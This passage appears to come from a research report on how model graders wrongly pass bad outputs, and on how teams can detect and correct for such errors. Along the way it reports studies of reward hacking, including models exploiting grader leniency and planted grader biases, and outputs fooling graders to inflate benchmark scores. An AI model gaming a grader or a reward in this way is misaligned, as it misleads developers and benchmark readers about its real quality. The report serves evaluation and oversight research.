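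The developer has the best chance of noticing these errors before training, by reading a sample of the selected runs. For *ANCHOR* (2026), annotators checked 100 runs that an automatic filter had graded and agreed with the filter on 87. Most of the rest were borderline. After training, a user may notice a mistake in the model's output but can't tell which examples caused it.

*Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes the successor to Fara-7B, uses stricter selection. A run must pass checks on correctness, efficiency and whether the agent stopped where it needed the user's permission. On artificial websites, a program also lists every change to the database, and a model grader judges whether those changes match the task.

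### False passes as rewards

Using a grader's verdicts as a reward can make its false passes more common as training goes on, whereas a grader used as a data filter judges a fixed set of outputs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this increase in medicine and science.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics for comparison, but its verdicts didn't affect training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. They counted a new mark as wrong if all three panel models judged that the criterion wasn't met.

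| Training grader | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Testing the grader before training would have understated the problem. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. The panel rejected nearly two-thirds of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited by the end of training.

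With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, scores on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria played no part in training, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. The reward kept rising, so it did not reveal this decline. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, HealthBench scores were still improving at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases where a grader wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36%, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes occurred in almost the same proportions for both. Splitting compound criteria might therefore help both graders, though the study didn't test it.

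#### A better grader with an incomplete rubric

Using the more accurate grader solved only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and from the original, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

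About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Training made the answers longer, with more factual claims and more wrong ones. A fault that no criterion covers can spread through a whole model in this way. The evidence is limited because the models on the panel could share errors and each setting had only one training run.

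#### Who could notice during training

A developer can detect the problem by comparing the trained and original models' answers without the rubric, or by using a separate benchmark. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sampled answers and calculated how much less likely the model was to write them without the rubric. This gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so it could indicate when to stop training.

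*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on one fixed list. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty graders in training, describes an experiment with eight biases planted in the grader. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. An automated auditor flagged all six affected runs.

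#### From a reward to the next model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless but clear case across several models. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI doesn't specify in the post whether a language model supplied the reward.

The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company discovered the cause.

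People noticed this error because they read the outputs. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the outputs asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Once the investigators knew what to look for, they could measure the problem with a word search. A false medical claim that a grader had rewarded would be much harder to find, because users might believe it and it could be worded in many ways.

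### False passes in a published score

*Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which models were trained against graders that reason before giving a verdict. Their outputs also fooled the stronger grader the researchers used as a check, and reached an 89.6% win rate in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that relies on model graders. Leaderboards usually show one number for each model, and a reader who saw only that figure could reasonably conclude that the model wrote exceptionally well.

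Someone who has the outputs can still find the error. When Rosset and colleagues reviewed AgentRewardBench's labels, they had access to the individual runs, so they could find mistakes that can't be seen in the benchmark's overall scores. In one run that human annotators had marked as a success, the agent had to find an item illustrated with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

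### Less scrutiny after a pass

People often discover a false fail when they investigate the rejection, but a false pass usually goes unreviewed, since most teams use a grader to avoid reading everything it accepts. Even when another model or a person does check the output again, the earlier verdict can make them less likely to find the fault.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this with models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. The models received each function with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes wrongly described a missing safety check as present, and others wrongly described an existing check as missing. Liu and Gao compared these with true notes about the same operations, across 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

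False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances. Models often responded to an alarm by looking for the check and finding it, but an assurance gave them no reason to look. The notes addressed particular operations rather than giving overall verdicts, but Liu and Gao cite another study in which labelling a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" influenced all eight models tested.

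This seems to conflict with the revision experiments, where models acted on many false complaints, but the tasks differed. Liu and Gao asked for a verdict on code the model could inspect, while Kumar and colleagues told the model to revise its work. A model may act on a complaint when told to make changes, even if it would dispute the same complaint when asked for a verdict.

Changing the instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. The best wording raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points at first, but failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new functions. Checking each note against the code in a separate call and telling the auditing model which notes were wrong worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was half as large and could be due to chance.

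People can also give too much weight to an automated verdict. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating in 82.3% of cases when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people in aviation and task monitoring overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, which is a closer parallel to a false pass.

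The evidence is mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that people rejected correct advice from an AI system more often than they followed incorrect advice. But the study couldn't test whether people would miss a problem because the system hadn't flagged it, which is the risk after a false pass.

Liu and Gao cite evidence that people rely less on an AI system's recommendation if they must make their own decision before seeing it. The annotators in *ANCHOR* judged each run this way, without knowing the grader's verdict. A team that checks a sample of its passed outputs can do the same by mixing in some rejected ones and hiding the verdicts, so the reviewer can't assume every output passed.

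## Clinical answers in Rwanda: keeping the errors a grader missed

A team can find its grader's false passes only if someone who knows the subject reads outputs that the grader accepted. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Williams, Rutunda and colleagues could look for such errors because clinicians and model graders had scored the same medical answers.

### Six clinicians and five graders

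Community health workers in Rwanda, who deliver frontline care with narrow training, wrote the questions to imitate requests for advice about patients. Williams and colleagues describe the material as 524 query–response pairs, but each of the 524 questions had up to six answers, about 3,000 in all. One answer came from a local clinician and the others from language models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The clinicians scored answers to 416 of the questions in English and to the other 108 in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language.

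Six general practitioners from one district hospital scored the answers in two groups of three. Two members of each group scored every answer independently from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, and the third led a discussion of any difference larger than one point. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the clinicians still disagreed.

The graders were five models from 2025. Each received the whole rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length, and scored all 11 criteria in one call. Williams and colleagues counted a grader as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column below shows how much the odds of a higher score rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer.

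| Grader | Criteria matched, of 11 | Overall, compared with the clinicians | Odds ratio for longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | no clear difference | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | more lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 (1 in the paper's discussion) | much harsher | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | much more lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | more lenient | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 |

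A grader can match an average score while misgrading every answer, for example by scoring half of them a point too high and the other half a point too low. Agreement on individual answers, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two models.

Williams and colleagues also combined the models into panels. The best panel, a weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma, matched the clinicians on five criteria. The researchers had chosen the weights to bring its scores close to the clinicians', so it might do worse on new answers. A plain average of all five models matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

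The panels were less sensitive to language than most of the single graders. In Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's average distance from the clinicians' scores grew by 0.24 points and GPT-5's by 0.12, while GPT-OSS's shrank by 0.13. The three panels' distances changed by 0.06 or less.

### Perfect scores on demographic bias

One criterion was how well an answer avoided bias based on age, gender, race, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. The models gave nearly every answer a perfect score, but the clinicians saw bias in some of the answers.

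The models' scores did not reveal the problem. Repeated runs of the same grader agreed closely, with an average weighted kappa of 0.90 across all criteria. The five models, from three companies, also agreed with one another on this point. Averaging their scores as a panel would not have helped, because all five scores were perfect. Without the clinicians' scores, a reader would have concluded that the answers were free of demographic bias.

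Williams and colleagues point out that medicine often has no objective standard of correctness, so a model that disagrees with clinicians may be right. They also used a simple prompt without Rwandan guidelines, and the criterion is broad. Narrower grading tasks in medicine have given better results. On HealthBench, whose criteria are specific to each conversation, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria examined. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time when sorting answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories (kappa 0.852).

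Human grading has its own biases and is expensive. The clinicians favoured answers written by fellow clinicians more strongly than any model favoured answers from its own family. They were paid $9.17 per answer, about 75 times the $0.122 it cost to grade an answer in Kinyarwanda with Claude, the most expensive model.

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the companion study by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), extends the cost comparison to a national service. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee. At Claude's price, it would cost about $1.8 million.

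Williams and colleagues conclude that it would be premature to phase out human experts. They think panels of models might be justifiable where users can tolerate imprecision, such as when screening out grossly unsuitable models. Li and colleagues similarly recommend, based on their 134 medical studies, that model graders complement clinical expertise.

### Why false passes stay hidden

Suppose a team rereads everything its grader fails. The invented grader from the first section fails 160 of 1,000 outputs, and the team finds that 120 of those are bad and 40 are good. The team can release the 40 and fix whatever caused the false fails. But it can't calculate the TNR, because the other 80 bad outputs are among the 840 that nobody reads.

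A second check on the passes would find some of those 80, but whichever check comes last, its misses stay hidden because nobody reads the outputs it accepts. Anthropic compares testing methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice stops what slips through a hole in another. This works only if the holes are in different places, and all five graders in the Rwandan study had the same hole for demographic bias.

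Users report some of the errors a grader misses, but Anthropic notes that such reports are sparse and lean towards severe problems. They also arrive after the output has reached someone. A health worker who receives a subtly biased answer may never report it.

Even people testing a grader tend to look at the outputs it failed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that writes graders and selects those that best match the user's verdicts. At the end, the tool showed them a table of every output and every grader's verdict. Only one of the nine went through it output by output to see whether the graders had failed the bad ones. The others mostly looked up the outputs that had been failed and checked whether those verdicts were fair.

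The repair of CORE-Bench, the agent benchmark from the first section, shows how a false fail is discovered. Opus 4.5 scored 42%, which was surprisingly low for a strong model, and an Anthropic researcher found faults in the grading. The score later rose to 95%, partly because he also ran the model in a different scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The results page *Claude Code*, named after that scaffold, lists 77.78% for Opus 4.5 running in it, which suggests that about 36 points of the rise came from the scaffold and about 17 from the corrected grading. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's maintainers at Princeton University corrected the errors by scoring the answers by hand and declared the benchmark solved.

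Anthropic reports that METR found a similar fault in its own tasks. In some, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the agent had to exceed it to pass, so models that followed the instructions failed.

Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if a capable model fails it in every one of many attempts. False passes are harder to notice, because a task that passes on every attempt looks easy. A team that repairs a benchmark by re-examining only the failed runs can only raise the score, even if the grader has been passing wrong answers.

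### Reading a random sample of the passes

The remedy is to have experts read a random sample of the outputs the grader passed. In the invented example, 80 of the 840 passed outputs are bad, so a sample of 50 would contain about five bad ones. The probability of finding none is below 1%.

A sample of 50 is more useful for finding a problem than for estimating how common it is. Five bad outputs in 50 are compatible with a true share of about 4% to 21%, or 36 to 180 of the 840 passes.

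The sample and the review of the fails together give estimates of the grader's TNR and TPR. Five bad outputs in the sample of 50 passes imply about 84 among all the passes. Adding the 120 bad outputs among the fails makes 204, so the estimated TNR is 120/204, or 0.59. The other passes, about 756, are good. Adding the 40 good outputs among the fails makes 796, so the estimated TPR is 756/796, or 0.95. Both estimates are close to the grader's true rates.

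The sample has to be random for this to work. A reviewer who picks the passes that look suspicious will find more misses per hour, but the team can't use those misses to estimate how many remain. The team can review both a random sample and the suspicious passes if it keeps the two groups separate.

Sampling is affordable even for a large service because its precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of outputs. At the Rwandan clinicians' fee, having one clinician read 1,000 answers that the grader passed would cost $9,170. If 10% of them were bad, the team would know the share of bad answers among all those passed to within about two percentage points, whether the service had answered 100,000 questions or 15 million.

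#### Grading without the verdict

The experts should decide without seeing the grader's verdict, as the annotators in *ANCHOR* did. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect people labelling texts, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The suggestions moved people's labels towards the model's and made them more confident but no faster.

When the researchers scored models against these labels, the F1 score for some categories was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. A team that tested its grader this way could badly overestimate the grader's TNR, because the reviewers would have approved some of the bad outputs that the grader passed. The annotators were crowdworkers on subjective tasks, and experts checking a date against a log would probably be harder to sway.

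The Rwandan clinicians had scored the answers for the companion study, so model graders couldn't have influenced them. But the clinicians may have influenced each other, and Williams and colleagues can't tell how much because they have no record of how the scores changed during discussion. A team should therefore save each expert's first verdict as well as the agreed one.

#### Criteria that change during grading

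Experts may also revise their idea of a bad output as they read, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some practitioners in their study wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. The practitioners were judging lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets, and two of them at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

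Several participants changed earlier grades. One instead twice failed an output they thought was acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues compare good grading practice to that of teachers, who adjust a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes and then regrade the earlier work.

The new criterion may not be better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined their criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of how far they were reacting to peculiarities of those outputs. A criterion rewritten to suit 20 outputs may not suit the next 1,000. The team can test this by applying the new wording to a fresh sample before regrading everything else.

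### Storing the misses and running them again

When the experts find an error the grader missed, the team should store everything needed to grade the output again. The table shows a record for the online shop from the first section. In this version the grader had the courier's log but misread it.

| What to store | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer asks where her order is. |
| Output | "It left the depot on 3 March and should arrive within two days." |
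| Source record | A copy of the courier's log: label printed on 3 March, parcel left the depot on 5 March. |
| Criterion and its version | Every date in the reply must match the courier's log (version 4). |
| Correct verdict and reason | Fail. The reply gives the date of the label as the date of departure. |
| Grader's verdict and explanation | Pass. "The log contains the date 3 March." |
| Versions | The grader's model and prompt, and the generator's model and prompt. |
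| How the team found it | Random sample of passes. |

The record needs a copy of the log because the original will change. Without the log, a later grader can only guess, as Kumar and colleagues showed by comparing graders with and without the source. The record also needs the reason for the miss, which helps identify the fix. This grader needs a criterion that names the right log entry, and telling it to be stricter might only add false fails. The version of the criterion should be recorded too, because the criterion can change. If the shop later decides that the label's date is acceptable, this record will no longer count as a miss.

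A team doesn't need many records to start. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 test cases drawn from real failures enough for a new agent, and suggests looking for more in the bug tracker and the messages to customer support.

The team should run the set again whenever it changes the grader's model, prompt or rubric, or the provider replaces the model. Rerunning the set is not enough when the generator changes, because the stored outputs came from the old one. The team can also have the new generator answer the stored inputs, check whether it repeats the old mistakes, and draw a new random sample of passes.

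Running the old grader again beside the new one makes the results easier to interpret. The old grader passed every item in the set, but its verdicts vary somewhat between runs, so it will now fail a few by chance. In an extreme case, if a grader had a 40% chance of missing each bad output on any run, an unchanged second run would catch about 60% of the ones it missed the first time. Most graders are more consistent than that, but a small improvement on the old misses could still be luck.

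The other precaution is to include good outputs that resemble the misses, such as a reply that correctly gives 5 March, because a grader that failed everything would catch every retained miss. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested web search in its Claude.ai app. A model that searched almost every time would have scored well on tests that only checked whether it searched when it should, so the team added questions that the model should answer from memory.

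#### Keeping part of the set away from the prompt

Whoever edits the grader's prompt can add a sentence for each known miss until the grader catches them all. The set then no longer shows whether the grader would catch a new error of the same kind. The team should therefore hold back part of the set and use it only to test the finished prompt. One practitioner in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to put graded outputs into the grader's prompt as examples. This may well help the grader, but a team that does it can't then use those outputs to test the grader.

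Similar misses should go on the same side of the split. If ten misses all involve confusing the label's date with the date of departure, and five are in each half, a prompt written for the first five will do well on the other five without being any better at finding other errors. Each time the team uses the held-back misses to choose between prompts, the chosen prompt fits them a little better, so they become a less reliable test and new misses have to replace them.

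### Correcting the pass rate

A team can also use experts' labels to correct the pass rate it reports. If q is the observed pass rate, the first section's formula can be solved for the true share of good outputs:

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the invented grader, this gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44/0.55 = 0.80. Rogan and Gladen introduced the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The regression on human labels that Jain and colleagues used for student feedback extends the same idea to many generators and graders at once.

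The formula can't help with a criterion like demographic bias in the Rwandan study, because it gives 0/0 when a grader passes everything, whatever the true share is.

#### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The correction relies on estimates of the TPR and TNR, which have errors of their own. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected figure. With n graded outputs, and human labels for m₀ bad outputs and m₁ good ones, it is

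[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + p² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Suppose the team has 1,000 graded outputs and human labels for a separate random sample of 100, of which 20 are bad and 80 are good. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00013, 0.00048 and 0.00038. Dividing their sum by 0.55² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.057, so the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Grading a million more outputs would shrink only the first term and narrow the interval by about one percentage point on each side.

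That interval is wide, but one calculated from the uncorrected pass rate would run from 82% to 86% and exclude the true value of 80%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected one almost never did, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

A simpler alternative is to ignore the grader and report the share of good outputs among the 100 that experts labelled. In this example that gives 80% with an interval of about 8 points on each side, compared with 11 for the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected figure is more precise than the experts' labels alone. By their condition, if 80% of outputs are good and the grader's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 0.89. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers,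 was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The correction is more useful when the team can reuse its labels. Suppose the share of good outputs falls to 50% the following month. The grader now passes 67.5% of outputs, and the formula recovers the 50% without any new labels. The team can't reuse the share of bad outputs among the passes in this way, because it rises from 9.5% to 29.6%.

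Reusing the grader's measured TPR and TNR assumes that they haven't changed, and this is the weakest point of the method. Suppose that a new generator makes more convincing mistakes and the TNR falls to 0.40, while 80% of outputs are still good. The grader then passes 88% of all outputs. A team that still uses the old TNR of 0.60 would correct this only to 87%.

Lee and colleagues say that a grader's error rates could change with the length and style of the outputs, among other factors. This is a realistic worry, because in the Rwandan results Claude and Gemini strongly favoured longer answers even though the prompt told them not to. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long outputs and combining the corrected figures.

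#### Why retained misses don't belong in the estimate

A random sample of 100 outputs contains only about 20 bad ones, and the interval would be slightly narrower with about 35 bad and 65 good. Using retained misses as the extra bad outputs would distort the estimate of the TNR, because the grader passed all of them. If the grader caught 12 of 20 randomly sampled bad outputs, the estimated TNR is 0.60. Adding ten retained misses lowers it to 12 of 30, or 0.40, and the corrected share of good outputs falls from 80% to 69%.

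### When the grader catches everything

After some work on the prompt, the grader might catch every one of 100 known bad outputs, but its true miss rate could still be about 3%. If it misses a share x of bad outputs, it catches 100 in a row with probability (1 − x)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when x is about 0.03. At the same 5% probability, a perfect result on 20 outputs is compatible with a miss rate of about 14%, and it takes about 300 outputs to bring that down to 1%.

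A service for all of Rwanda's community health workers would answer about 15 million questions a year. If 1% of the answers were bad (an assumed figure), a grader that missed 3% of the bad ones would pass 4,500 of them a year.

Even the 3% limit holds only if the 100 items are a random sample of the bad outputs the grader will be given, and retained misses are not. They contain the faults that experts happened to find and could recognise, often in outputs from a generator the team has since replaced. Holding some of them back doesn't make the sample random. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam points out that unseen examples need not represent the people, languages and situations a system will encounter. For example, a set of only English answers can't show that MedGemma becomes more lenient in Kinyarwanda.

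New faults will therefore turn up first in new samples. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week, and they can add any errors the grader missed directly to the set.
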